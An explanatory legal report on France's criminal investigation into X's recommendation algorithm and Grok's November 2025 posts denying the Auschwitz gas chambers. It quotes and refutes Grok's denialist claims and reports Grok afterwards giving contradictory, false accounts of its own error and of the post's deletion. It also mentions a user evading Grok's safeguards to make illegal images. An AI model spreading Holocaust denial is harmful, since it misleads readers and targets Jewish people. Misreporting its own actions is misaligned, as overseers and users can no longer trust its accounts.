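# The French criminal investigation into X's algorithm and Grok's Holocaust-denial posts

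## What is being investigated, and how does a French criminal case proceed?

Since January 2025 French prosecutors have been investigating the social network X, formerly Twitter, for a growing list of suspected crimes. The case began with X's recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses and orders the posts each user sees, after two reports that someone was using it for foreign interference. In November 2025 it widened to Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies publicly to users on X. Grok had denied in French that the Nazis used the Auschwitz gas chambers for murder. In January 2026 the prosecutors added sexual deepfakes, fabricated images of real people that Grok produced at users' request.

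Investigating judges now run the case. The Paris prosecutor's office (*parquet de Paris*) announced in a press release of 7 May 2026 that it had opened a judicial investigation the day before. It had also asked the judges to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. That step (*mise en examen*) makes a person or company an official suspect, but it is neither a conviction nor an order to stand trial.

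In late August, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reported that the prosecutor in charge of the cybercrime section was calling, in a book due out on 2 September, for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. This is the latest indication of the case's status, and it suggests that the judges had not yet granted the request. The evidence is indirect and thin, though, because books go to press some time before they appear.

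### The parties

The cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, which Laure Beccuau heads, opened the case. The section has jurisdiction over cybercrime throughout France and is part of JUNALCO, the national jurisdiction against organised crime, according to the French-American Foundation's *Johanna Brousse*. Brousse has led the section since September 2020. She also directed the investigation that led to the arrest of Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, in August 2024, according to Noude. The prosecutors asked the gendarmerie, a military force with police duties, whose national cyber unit is UNCyber, to do the detective work.

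Three linked companies are on the other side of the case: X Corp, which runs the social network; xAI, which makes Grok; and X.AI Holdings Corp, the group's holding company. Their ownership has changed during the case. Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), a summary of a Wired report, describes xAI as X Corp's parent and reports that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX is not among the companies the prosecutors want placed under formal investigation.

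The prosecutors summoned Musk and Yaccarino as de facto and legal managers of X at the time of the events. A de facto manager runs a company in practice, whatever their title. According to the French law firm DDG, in *Raid on X's French Offices and Summons of Elon Musk* (2026), an executive can be personally liable when an offence results from decisions, omissions or organisational failures within their authority. Investigators therefore have to find out who made which decisions.

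Yaccarino was chief executive from May 2023 to July 2025, according to *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026). She had left before Grok's posts about Auschwitz and the wave of deepfakes at the turn of the year. The May press release lists the offences and the suspects separately, without linking suspects to particular offences. On the dates alone, the accusations about the algorithm fit Yaccarino's tenure much better than those about Grok.

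### When the investigation began

Press reports often date the investigation from July 2025, when the Paris prosecutor's office announced, on 11 July, that it had entrusted an investigation of X to the gendarmerie on 9 July. Hendrix puts the "formal" opening in July but dates the start of the investigation to January.

The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime section opened the investigation in January 2025, according to the office's press release of 3 February 2026. The section had received two reports on 12 January 2025, one from a member of parliament and the other from a senior official at a French public institution. Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X* (2026) gives 12 January as the opening date, but the prosecutors name only the month. Before calling in the gendarmerie, the prosecutors ran their own checks and gathered contributions from French researchers and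 material from public institutions. The case was public before July, as the weekly *Le Canard enchaîné* had reported on the official's complaint in February 2025, Hendrix notes.

### From preliminary investigation to trial

A French case of this kind can go through two rounds of investigation before anyone decides whether to hold a trial. Prosecutors run the first, the preliminary investigation (*enquête préliminaire*), with the police or gendarmerie. They can open it on a report of a possible offence, without any particular level of proof. According to DDG, prosecutors can end this stage by dropping the case, prosecuting the suspects, or opening a judicial investigation.

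During the preliminary stage, investigators may question a suspect without arresting them, in a voluntary interview (*audition libre*). The code of criminal procedure requires plausible reasons to suspect the person, which is a low threshold. Reuters explains that the suspect may leave at any time and may stay silent, but investigators record any statement, and it can have legal consequences. Musk and Yaccarino were due to attend such interviews on 20 April 2026 and did not appear, but the investigation could continue without them.

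The second stage, the judicial investigation (*information judiciaire*), begins when prosecutors send investigating judges a formal application that identifies the suspected offences. French law requires this stage only for the most serious crimes. The offences listed in this case are all in the middle category, *délits*, for which the longest prison term is ordinarily ten years, so prosecutors could choose whether to open a judicial investigation. When they did, control passed to the judges, who are independent and must look for evidence in a suspect's favour as well as against. Prosecutors can still request particular steps but cannot order them.

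The case was criminal from the start. The change in May affected who runs it and what they can do to a suspect. Quartz (2026) described that change as an upgrade to a criminal investigation, which is a common misunderstanding.

An investigating judge may place someone under formal investigation only if serious or consistent evidence makes it likely that they took part in an offence, as perpetrator or accomplice. Several weaker clues that point the same way can be enough. The judges make this decision and may refuse the prosecutors' request. They can instead make someone an assisted witness (*témoin assisté*), an intermediate status for a person against whom there is some evidence. An assisted witness has the right to a lawyer and to see the case file.

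A judge normally summons and hears a suspect before placing them under formal investigation. Two suspects had already missed an appointment, so the prosecutors asked for an alternative. If the suspects do not appear, the judges could issue a warrant that would itself place them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Staying out of France therefore does not protect Musk from becoming a formal suspect, though it may well protect him from arrest.

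When the investigating judges have finished, they decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. If there is not, they dismiss the case (*non-lieu*). Otherwise they send it to the criminal court, the *tribunal correctionnel*, where professional judges sit without a jury. The investigating judges can also dismiss the case for some suspects or offences and send the rest to trial, so a trial could be much narrower than the investigation. The court may convict only if the evidence convinces it of guilt, and any doubt counts in the defendant's favour.

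### The suspected offences

The prosecutors have published three lists of suspected offences. The first, in July 2025, had two entries, but the word "notably" indicated that it was not exhaustive. The second, in February 2026, had seven entries, and the third, in May 2026, had nine. The table has ten rows because it lists separately the two offences concerning images of minors, which the prosecutors merged into one entry in May.

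The French penal code calls a computer system an "automated data-processing system". It defines an "organised group" (*bande organisée*) as any group or agreement formed to prepare an offence, if some concrete act shows the preparation. Committing an offence as an organised group raises the penalty and can give investigators stronger powers.

| Suspected offence, in plain words | July 2025 | February 2026 | May 2026 | Maximum for an individual |
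|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorting the operation of an automated data-processing system, in an organised group | New | Yes | Yes | 10 years, €300,000 |
| Fraudulently extracting data from such a system, in an organised group | New | Yes | Yes | 10 years, €300,000 |
| Complicity in possessing pornographic images of minors | No | New | Yes | 5 years, €75,000 |
| Complicity in distributing or offering such images, in an organised group | No | New | Yes | 10 years, €500,000 |
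| Sexual deepfakes of a person who has not consented | No | New | Yes | 2 years, €60,000; for online publication, 3 years, €75,000 |
| Denial of crimes against humanity | No | New | Yes | 1 year, €45,000 |
| Running an illegal online platform, in an organised group | No | New | Yes | 10 years, €1 million |
| Collecting personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means | No | No | New | 5 years, €300,000 |
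| Processing personal data without proper security | No | No | New | 5 years, €300,000 |
| Breaching the secrecy of electronic correspondence | No | No | New | 1 year, €45,000 |

"New" marks the first of the three lists on which an offence appears, but investigators may have taken it up earlier. According to Reuters, they had added Holocaust denial and the images of minors in November 2025 and the deepfakes in January 2026. Part of the background to the accusation about images of minors is that X, according to prosecutors, replaced its child-protection tool, SAFER, with an in-house system in 2025. The authorities counted 81.4% fewer France-related reports from X to the American clearing house for such material between June and October. That fall could also reflect fewer images or a different way of counting, and it does not prove complicity, which in French law requires knowing help. The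 three offences added in May are harder to assess because prosecutors announced them without giving any facts.

The penalties come from the penal code, except the one for Holocaust denial, which is in the press law of 1881. Prosecutors gave the lower figure for deepfakes in January, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*, a Hungarian news report. The higher figure looks more relevant now, since the May list refers specifically to distribution through an online service.

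The organised-group label doubles the maximum prison term for the two original offences to ten years. Without it, distorting the operation of a system carries up to five years in prison and a €150,000 fine, according to the statutory text reproduced in Le Blog du Hacker's *Lois Hacking*. A course text from Université Paris-Saclay gives the same figures for fraudulent extraction. Until recently, the label would have made no difference to a company like X, because the 2015 wording, in a copy of the code held by the Council of Europe, reserved the ten-year maximum for attacks on personal-data systems run by the State. *Amendement No CL722* (Cubertafon, Lingemann and colleagues, 2022) proposed deleting that condition, and the change became law in January 2023.

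The illegal-platform offence has the heaviest fine and is the least tested. Mullenex (2026), in *Article 323-3-2 of the French Criminal Code*, traces it to a January 2023 law aimed at sales of weapons and drugs on the dark web. A platform commits the offence if it knowingly lets users deal in manifestly illegal products, content or services, and either admits only people who use tools that hide their connection or neglects certain legal duties, such as keeping metadata or giving users a way to report illegal content.

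Mullenex sees a risk that prosecutors will use the offence as a catch-all against any platform that hosts illegal material and has separately breached a regulatory duty. Failure to publish an annual moderation report, for instance, seems unlikely to show that a platform knew about a particular illegal sale. The main dispute is likely to be over the word "knowingly", since platforms have no general duty to monitor what users post. As of March 2026, no prosecution under the article had succeeded.

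When a French court convicts someone of several offences in one trial, the prison term cannot exceed the highest maximum for any one of them, and the same rule applies to fines. For the offences on the May list, an individual faces at most ten years in prison and a €1 million fine. Under the code, the maximum fine for a company is five times as high, or €5 million. That is a small sum for a group of this size, and the threat to Musk and Yaccarino personally seems the more serious part of the case.

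The EU's proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, are separate from the French criminal case. There, the European Commission acts as a regulator, which can fine companies but cannot send anyone to prison. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its blue check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data, and in late January 2026 it opened an investigation into Grok's sexual deepfakes, as AFP reported in *France summons Musk for questioning as X deepfake backlash grows*. The two cases overlap on the illegal-platform offence, because neglecting certain duties can help to make a platform criminally liable in France, and some of those duties come from the Digital Services Act.

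## Can changing how X ranks posts be a computer crime?

It might be, but prosecutors would have to apply an offence aimed at attacks on computer systems to a company's control of its own system. The closest ruling by France's highest criminal court protects people who openly delete data they have the right to change. The prosecutors' best argument is probably that X secretly ran its feed differently from how it described it to users.

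### The two reports of January 2025

Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament from President Emmanuel Macron's party, sent one of the two reports. He complained of recent changes to X's algorithm, unclear criteria for those changes and a narrower range of views on the platform. He also alleged that Musk had personally intervened in running it, according to an AFP report in Courthouse News. Bothorel's legal theory from the start was that biased algorithms had probably distorted the operation of an automated data-processing system, according to Euronews' *Paris prosecutors search French offices of Elon Musk's X* (2026).

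Bothorel was worried about Musk's influence on politics, especially in Germany, and went to prosecutors because of "the silence from European authorities", according to a Euractiv report in the Kyiv Post. That January Musk had hosted an interview on X with Alice Weidel, a leader of the German far right.

The other report came from a cybersecurity director in the French civil service. The official said a major change to the algorithm had produced a surge of hateful, racist and homophobic political content. The aim was to skew democratic debate in France, according to the complaint, as quoted in a POLITICO extract on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre site.

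The prosecutors did not explain what they meant by "foreign interference". The only foreigner in the passages the press quoted is Musk, who joined the US government that month. Iordanoff and Sother (2025), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes*, a National Assembly report, list four features of digital foreign interference: an intention to harm the nation's fundamental interests, plainly false or misleading content, artificial or automated mass distribution, and a foreign actor, who need not be a state. Musk could meet the last condition, but the others are harder to meet, since a feed can favour one side's sincere opinions without spreading anything false.

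In its July 2025 statement, the Paris prosecutor's office did not say what its early checks and outside contributors had found, and it did not name a foreign state.

Under French law, a special aggravating circumstance can apply to attacks on computer systems carried out for the purpose of interference, as the Ministère de la Justice explains in its legal guidance note *L'appréhension judiciaire de la lutte contre les manipulations de l'information* (2026). The list of offences that the Parquet de Paris sent to the investigating judges in May 2026 does not include this circumstance. The judges could still add it, but for now the "foreign" part of the accusation appears only in the history of the case.

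### How the feed ranks posts

X users can choose between two main feeds. "Following" shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. "For You", the default, adds posts from accounts they don't follow and orders posts differently. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) confirmed both differences from users' own feeds.

A feed of this kind typically works in four steps. The software first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some that similar users liked. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to or share each post. Next, the software multiplies each probability by a weight, which reflects how much the company values that action, and adds up the results to get the post's score. Finally, it applies rules such as removing posts from blocked accounts, and shows the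 highest-scoring posts first.

In this example with invented numbers, only likes and replies affect a post's ranking. The company raises the weight of a reply from 1 to 5 and keeps the weight of a like at 1.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score when a reply counts 1 | Score when a reply counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 12% | 2% | 14 | 22 |
| A newspaper report | 10% | 1% | 11 | 15 |
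| A stranger's angry political post | 4% | 5% | 9 | 29 |

The angry post moves from last place to first, although neither the posts nor the user has changed. The new weight has nothing to do with politics. An engineer could make the same edit to encourage livelier conversations or angrier politics, so the effect on the feed is not enough to establish the motive. A rule that doubled the score of every post by one named politician would be much more incriminating.

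### Does the offence fit?

Article 323-2 of the *Code pénal* punishes anyone who hinders or distorts the operation of an automated data-processing system. "Distort" presumably means making a system depart from how it is supposed to work, because a literal reading that could cover any change to the ranking weights would also cover every software update. The main weakness of the case is that a company normally decides how its own system is supposed to work.

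The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n°2790 du 7 janvier 2020* makes the case harder for prosecutors. It concerned management software that let pharmacists delete records of cash sales. The tax authorities complained about the companies that made and sold it, but an investigating judge dismissed the case and the court upheld the dismissal. Despite the suspicion of tax fraud, it held that the offences in articles 323-1 to 323-3 do not apply to someone who has the right to access and modify data and deletes some without hiding this from other users of the system. By the same reasoning, a political motive would not be enough to make X's control of its own feed a computer crime.

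The words about hiding could help prosecutors. X's users cannot see the weights, and if X told them that the feed followed their interests while it secretly favoured one side, prosecutors could argue that it had hidden the change from other users. But the court decided only that one kind of open deletion is not an offence, so the ruling does not establish that every hidden change is one.

An investigation of TikTok suggests that prosecutors have this argument in mind. The Parquet de Paris announced it in November 2025, and it includes the same distortion offence. The office said investigators would compare how the algorithm works with how TikTok presents it to users. For X, that would mean comparing the software it ran with the company's public descriptions, including the source code it published in 2023.

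A 1996 Cour de cassation ruling gives prosecutors some support for treating secrecy as part of the crime. The court held that a supplier commits an offence by deliberately putting a virus into a client's software, or by knowing of a virus there and failing to warn the client. But the virus affected the client's system, whereas a change to X's ranking leaves the user's phone working as before.

#### Fraud, victims and intent

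Prosecutors may not need to prove fraud for the distortion offence, because article 323-2 does not contain the word "fraudulently". They do need to prove it for the other original accusation, extracting data, which comes under article 323-3. In the related offence of breaking into a system, "fraudulently" means that offenders knew they had no authorisation, according to Université Paris-Saclay. That meaning is hard to apply to a company reading its own servers, and prosecutors have not said who extracted which data, or from where. If they are concerned about X's use of its users' data, the offence of unfairly collecting personal data, which they added in May 2026, seems to fit better.

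It is also unclear who the victim is. The code places these offences among those against property, where the obvious victim is the system's owner, but here the owner is a suspect. The victims might instead be readers whom X misled about their feed, or authors whose posts it buried. The answer also matters for jurisdiction because, according to the Ministère de la Justice, French law treats an online offence as committed in France if it harms a person who lives there or an organisation based there. Identified users in France would fit that rule much better than a general harm to democracy.

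Negligence is probably not enough for the distortion offence, because French law generally requires intent for offences of this class, although DDG describes prosecutors as looking for "faulty or negligent use" of automated systems. Investigators would need to show that someone at X knew what a change would do to the feed and made it anyway. Internal messages and records of code changes could show this. According to DDG, investigators in the February 2026 search sought technical information on ranking and documents about who made decisions.

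Test results could be even more useful. Iordanoff and Sother explain that developers often choose between trial versions of an algorithm because they cannot predict a change's effects with certainty. X could therefore plausibly argue that any political effect was accidental. But that defence would fail if its staff saw in a trial that one version favoured a party and kept it for that reason.

#### Is this hacking law or press law?

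X accuses the prosecutors of distorting French law to restrict free speech, according to Hendrix. There is a serious legal argument behind this accusation. A newspaper may favour one party without committing a crime, and choosing which posts to show first is arguably the same kind of editorial choice.

France also has an offence of publishing false news, in its press law of 1881. It applies only if the publisher acts in bad faith and the news disturbs the public peace or could do so, and the maximum penalty is a €45,000 fine. Prosecutors ordinarily have three months to act on a press offence, and they must specify the facts and the charge precisely. It would be odd if a platform's managers risked ten years in prison for ranking one side's true posts higher, but at most a fine if the platform itself published deliberate lies.

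The argument for treating a ranking change as a computer crime is that it deceives users about a machine, whatever opinions the machine promotes. Newspaper readers know that an editor chose the articles, but X's users may believe that their feed simply reflects their own tastes. The Ministère de la Justice supports the general idea that computer-crime laws can help combat the manipulation of information, but its example is fraudulently altering or deleting data in a system. That sounds more like a hacker changing a news site than an owner adjusting a feed.

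DDG offers a narrower version of the accusation, in which X's algorithm amplified illegal content or failed to limit its spread. That version would not cover lawful opinions, but it would also make the distortion offence less necessary, because prosecutors could pursue X for complicity in the illegal posts. The editorial argument also carries a risk for X, because the more X presents ranking as its own editorial choice, the harder it may be to claim the legal protection of a host, a service that merely stores what users post.

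The objection seems convincing to the extent that the feed only favors one side, but it would be much weaker against a secret boost for chosen accounts.

### What research shows about X's feed

Studies of the feed are relevant to three different claims. The first is bias, meaning that the algorithm shows more of one side than a neutral baseline (usually the chronological feed) would. The second is deliberate manipulation, which requires someone at X to have intended that result. The third is foreign direction, which requires a foreign state or group to have steered it.

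The newest evidence, from *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026), is about bias. AI agents with 14 fixed personas operated 1,120 X accounts for 24 days, starting on the day of the US presidential election in November 2024. For each post, the agents decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each account used both feeds.

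Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the Following feed and about 18% of For You, a relative increase of 23.3%. Left-leaning posts were 6.1% less common in For You, a difference that could be due to chance, and toxic posts were 39.2% more common. Personalisation does not explain the increase in right-leaning posts, which was about as large for left-leaning accounts (22.3%) as for right-leaning ones (24.5%).

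This is good evidence of bias shortly before the French complaints, though it comes from artificial users in the United States. It does not establish a motive. For example, Trump's supporters may have been unusually active after his victory, and an algorithm that rewards engagement would then have favoured their posts without anyone at X intending it.

Gauthier and colleagues tested the effect on real people by randomly assigning American users to either the chronological or the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The experiment was completed by 4,965 people. Switching to the algorithm made people who had previously used the chronological feed 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They also became 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.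 Their party allegiance did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable opposite effect, perhaps because people kept following the conservative activists they had discovered through it.

The algorithm's effect on the political mix of the feed was fairly small. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts made up 32% and 33%. Liberal posts were still almost twice as common as conservative ones in the algorithmic feed, so the bias is in how the two feeds differ. The largest change was to news organisations, whose share of posts fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. The experiment shows bias with political consequences, and some of the opinions moved closer to the Kremlin's, but it was not designed to find out whether anyone at X or abroad wanted this.

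The algorithm also favoured the right before Musk bought Twitter, which makes it harder to infer manipulation from bias under his ownership. Twitter's own researchers found in a randomised experiment that the algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and media outlets. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), an outside audit covering the 2022 US midterm elections, supports that result.

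The best public evidence of deliberate manipulation is an episode that Iordanoff and Sother recount from the technology newsletter Platformer, which relied on documents and employees' accounts. In February 2023, a post by Joe Biden about the Super Bowl got more views than Musk's. Musk demanded a solution that night, and engineers wrote special rules to promote his posts. At first, users' feeds showed almost nothing else. The episode shows that X had overridden its normal ranking on its owner's orders, but it happened two years before the French complaints, and rules that favoured one man do not show a plan to influence French politics.

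Iordanoff and Sother also cite a Queensland University of Technology study, which found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% from July 2024, the month he endorsed Trump. They take this as proof that X changed the algorithm again. The rise suggests a change, but the endorsement would also have attracted attention, and view counts alone cannot separate the two causes.

France's national research centre, the CNRS, found that the feed was 49% more toxic than the posts from the accounts people followed, compared with 32% before Musk bought the company. This finding is closer to the civil servant's complaint about hateful content. It suggests that the bias towards toxic posts grew under Musk's ownership, but doesn't establish why.

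None of this research shows foreign direction. The closest the National Assembly report comes is an American group's discovery of 1,200 apparent bots that had posted 100 million messages supporting Trump or Vladimir Putin. Even if a foreign state ran them, that would be evidence of outsiders exploiting X. To use it in a case against the company, prosecutors would have to show that X knowingly helped.

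## What did Grok say about Auschwitz, and who can answer for it in law?

Anyone on X could read what Grok posted about Auschwitz, whereas changes to X's ranking software are hidden. The posts almost certainly count as Holocaust denial under French law. Finding someone to convict is much harder, because no person wrote them and the press law of 1881 appears to rule out prosecuting companies for this offence.

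### The posts of November 2025

On 17 November 2025, X users were discussing the Holocaust under a post by a French neo-Nazi convicted of denying it. One of them asked Grok whether the Nazis had originally built the gas chambers at Auschwitz as disinfection rooms, according to *Elon Musk's Grok goes viral for reviving a long-debunked claim about Auschwitz* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025).

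Grok replied in French that the plans of the crematoria showed facilities "designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus". Zyklon B was a cyanide-based pesticide. Grok also claimed that the ventilation was unsuited to mass executions and that the cyanide traces were too small for repeated gassings. It attributed the survival of the accepted "narrative" to laws against questioning it, one-sided education and a cultural taboo, according to The JC (2025), a British Jewish newspaper. That last claim makes the reply hard to defend as a neutral summary of what deniers believe.

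The post had a million views and was still online on the evening of 19 November, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*, an AFP report published by Justice Info. The JC reports that the post was online for three days in total. The Auschwitz Memorial, the museum at the site of the camp, replied publicly on 19 November that denying the Holocaust broke X's rules. It cited SS documents, testimony and photographs taken by the resistance as proof that the Nazis murdered people there with Zyklon B.

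Grok's later replies contradicted one another. On 18 November, it told another user in German that the claim was false and attributed it to a "glitch". It also said X had deleted the post immediately, although AFP could still see it the next evening. Elsewhere it denied making the claim. In later posts, Grok acknowledged the error and described the murders correctly. It gave accurate answers when the Associated Press tested it on 21 November, according to the agency's report in Newsday. X issued no clarification with the corrections.

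### Why the claim is false

The SS used Zyklon B at Auschwitz to kill people in gas chambers and to disinfect clothing and living quarters. Deniers present disinfection as its only use, which the camp's own records disprove. An SS inventory of 30 July 1943 covered every disinfection room in the complex and did not include the gas chambers, a spokesman for the Memorial told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien. Building plans show undressing rooms, openings for introducing Zyklon B, lifts for corpses and large cremation ovens. The ventilation, which Grok treated as evidence of disinfection, allowed the SS to clear the gas quickly after a killing.

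The argument about cyanide traces comes largely from the Leuchter Report. Its author, Fred Leuchter, falsely claimed to be an engineer and illegally took samples from the ruins. The manager of the laboratory that tested them later said that Leuchter's method made the results practically meaningless. The argument is also wrong about the chemistry, because hydrogen cyanide kills people much faster than lice and at much lower concentrations, so one would expect less residue in a gas chamber than in a delousing room.

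### Who complained

Two French associations, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH) and SOS Racisme, announced a joint criminal complaint on 20 November. They were also reporting the post to Pharos, the police platform for illegal online content, and to Arcom, the regulator that oversees platforms' moderation. In their statement, *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025), they argued that such a failure was predictable because X's algorithms favoured hateful content and conspiracy theories.

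Three ministers, including the industry minister, Roland Lescure, reported Grok's posts to prosecutors under a provision that requires public officials to report possible crimes. They suggested two offences, denial of crimes against humanity and racially motivated defamation, but only the first appears on the prosecutors' later lists.

The Paris prosecutor's office announced on 19 November that it had added the posts to its existing investigation and would analyse how the AI worked.

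### Why did Grok produce the text?

Neither X nor xAI immediately answered the Associated Press's questions about the posts. Grok itself produced the "glitch" explanation, which attributed the error to unfiltered training data. This explanation is almost useless as evidence, because a chatbot generates an account of its own errors in the same way as any other text and does not normally have access to the company's records. Grok's account of the deletion, for example, was wrong.

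xAI was more forthcoming after Grok praised Adolf Hitler in July 2025. The company experimented with Grok's standing instructions, which the software adds to every user's question, to find out which ones were responsible. Its explanation, as quoted by Willison (2025), blamed several lines, including one telling Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its answer.

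A similar instruction could explain what happened in November, since Grok was replying in a thread that a neo-Nazi had started, but nobody has published evidence that one was in force. Training is another possible cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, thought that both the instructions and the material Grok draws on had probably contributed to the July posts. Historians have little reason to debate whether the gas chambers were for disinfection, while deniers constantly raise it, so a model that imitates what people write about the subject may pick up the deniers' answer.

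To choose between these explanations, investigators would need the version of the model that X was running on 17 November, the instructions it was using at the time, and a record of who had changed those instructions. They would also need the full input, including the thread and anything the software had looked up. The training data could show how much denialist material the model had learned from and whether anyone had tried to remove it.

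With the old model and instructions, an expert could ask the same question hundreds of times, then repeat the test with one instruction removed at a time. If the denial stopped when a particular instruction was removed, investigators would want to know who wrote it and what xAI's tests had shown. If the denial appeared once in several hundred attempts whatever the instructions, an accident would be more likely. Tests of today's Grok cannot settle this, because xAI may have changed the model, the instructions or both.

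xAI had announced in July that it was acting to block hate speech before Grok posted it. Logs from that filter might show that it missed the Auschwitz reply, or that someone had weakened it. X's moderation records should show when an employee first saw the post and who took it down. Those facts could matter more for criminal liability than the cause of the error.

### The offence

France made Holocaust denial a specific crime in the Gayssot Act of 13 July 1990, which added article 24 bis to the press law of 1881. Deniers had escaped punishment under existing offences by writing cautiously and posing as historians, according to the French constitutional court's *Commentaire Décision n° 2015-512 QPC du 8 janvier 2015* (2016). Opponents objected that Parliament was establishing an official version of history, and the Senate rejected the bill three times.

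The offence has four elements:

- The speaker contests the existence of a crime. Outright denial counts, but so do insinuation, expressions of doubt and, in bad faith, an outrageous understatement of the number of victims.
- The crime is a crime against humanity as defined for the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the war. The perpetrators must have belonged to an organisation that the tribunal declared criminal, such as the SS, or a French or international court must have convicted them.
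- The statement is public. The law covers electronic communication but not confidential exchanges.
- The speaker acts intentionally. Article 24 bis does not mention intent, so courts infer it from the words, looking at the speaker's objectivity, caution and good or bad faith.

Grok's reply easily meets the first three. It disputed mass murder by the SS in a public thread, and a court would not have to re-examine the history.

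The fourth is the problem. A court can infer intent from the words a pamphlet's author chose, but no person chose Grok's words, so the text alone is weak evidence of what anyone at X or xAI knew or wanted.

A challenge to the law itself would probably fail. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld article 24 bis in January 2016, reasoning that denying these crimes is in itself an incitement to racism and antisemitism. The European Court of Human Rights has also repeatedly rejected complaints from convicted deniers. In *Garaudy v. France* (2003) it held that a writer who disputed the reality and scale of the Holocaust was abusing the right to free speech to rehabilitate the Nazi regime. In 2015 it ruled against Switzerland for convicting a Turkish politician who had denied that the Armenian massacres were a genocide, but it distinguished that case from Holocaust denial. All these rulings concern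 people expressing their own views, so they are of limited use in a case about a chatbot.

Prosecutors have a year to start proceedings for this offence instead of the usual three months, and each step in the investigation or prosecution restarts that period, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2024-1088 QPC du 17 mai 2024* (2024). They opened the judicial investigation less than six months after the posts. But if their application to the judges did not describe the facts and the offence precisely enough, the defence could have the proceedings on this count annulled.

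### Who could be liable?

Ordinary criminal law holds the person who committed the act liable, but the press law sets a fixed order of liability. The publication's director or publisher comes first and is presumed to have approved the text. If there is none, liability passes to the author, then the printer and finally the distributor. When the director is prosecuted, the author is treated as an accomplice.

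#### The user

The user who asked about the gas chambers is an unlikely defendant. A question can amount to denial if it insinuates that the murders did not happen, but sincerely asking whether a well-known claim is true does not. The case would be stronger against someone who manipulated Grok into producing denial in order to spread it, or who reposted its answer approvingly.

xAI has taken the position that users can be responsible for what Grok makes. In July 2026 it sued one whom it accused of getting round Grok's safeguards to generate illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). The Auschwitz reply looks different, since an apparently simple question was enough to produce it.

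#### X as host

X would probably prefer a court to treat it as a host, which is generally not liable for users' content until it knows that the content is illegal. That protection fits Grok's replies badly because, although a user asked the question, the denial came from software that X's own group makes and runs. X Corp could argue that xAI is a separate company and therefore just another user of the network, but this seems rather artificial, since X built Grok into its service.

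Even if X counted only as a host, it would have had to act promptly once it knew about the post. The Memorial's reply on 19 November was a public warning, and the post apparently came down within about a day. Whether that was prompt enough depends partly on when X received its first report of the post, which could have been as early as 17 November.

On 16 June 2026, the EU Court of Justice made host status harder to claim, in two joined cases from France (C-188/24 and C-190/24). The relevant one concerned Coyote System, a driving-assistance service whose users warn one another about roadside checks. France wanted the power to stop it from passing on some of these warnings. The court held that a host must have neither knowledge nor control of the information it stores. According to the court's press release, *Services de la société de l'information* (CJUE, 2026), a service has control if it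 uses an algorithm to decide under what conditions, how and in what order of priority to pass on users' information.

That comes close to describing X's feed. If national courts apply the reasoning to social networks, X could lose its protection for ordinary users' posts as well. But a driving app that processes short, standard alerts is quite different from a network carrying every kind of speech. In 2021 the same court held that automatic recommendations were not enough to show that YouTube knew about particular illegal videos. The new ruling is based on control rather than knowledge, and it isn't clear how to reconcile the two rulings. The new ruling also interprets the e-commerce directive of 2000, but the rule on hosts is now in the Digital Services Act, which regulates recommendation algorithms without treating every platform that uses one as a publisher.

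The judgment adds less to the Auschwitz accusation than it might seem, because X's claim to be a mere host of Grok's words was already weak. Prosecutors must also still prove every element of the offence against a company that loses the hosting exemption.

#### X or xAI as publisher

It is more natural to see X or xAI as Grok's publisher, because they decided that it would answer in public, wrote its instructions and let it post without human approval. But the companies may not be criminally liable on this charge. Article 121-2 of the penal code normally allows French companies to be held criminally liable for what their managers or representatives do on their behalf. Article 43-1 of the press law, reproduced in Legifrance's *Loi du 29 juillet 1881 sur la liberté de la presse* (2018), excludes that rule for offences covered by that law's order of responsibility. Article 93-4 of the 1982 law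 on audiovisual communication, which adapts the order to online services, appears to contain the same exclusion.

Prosecutors could argue that the ban on charging companies does not cover messages that users post without a publisher's control, because the order of responsibility does not apply to those messages in the usual way. However, the wording of article 43-1 counts against this argument, because it refers to types of offence, and Holocaust denial is one of them wherever it appears. The argument would also require prosecutors to treat Grok's reply as a user's message, which would help X claim to be a host.

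If article 43-1 still applies as written, the prosecutors' request to place three companies under formal investigation would have to be based on other offences on the list.

#### Musk or Yaccarino

This leaves the managers, of whom Musk is the more plausible suspect because Yaccarino had left X before the posts. However, the prosecutors summoned him as de facto manager of X, whereas xAI made Grok.

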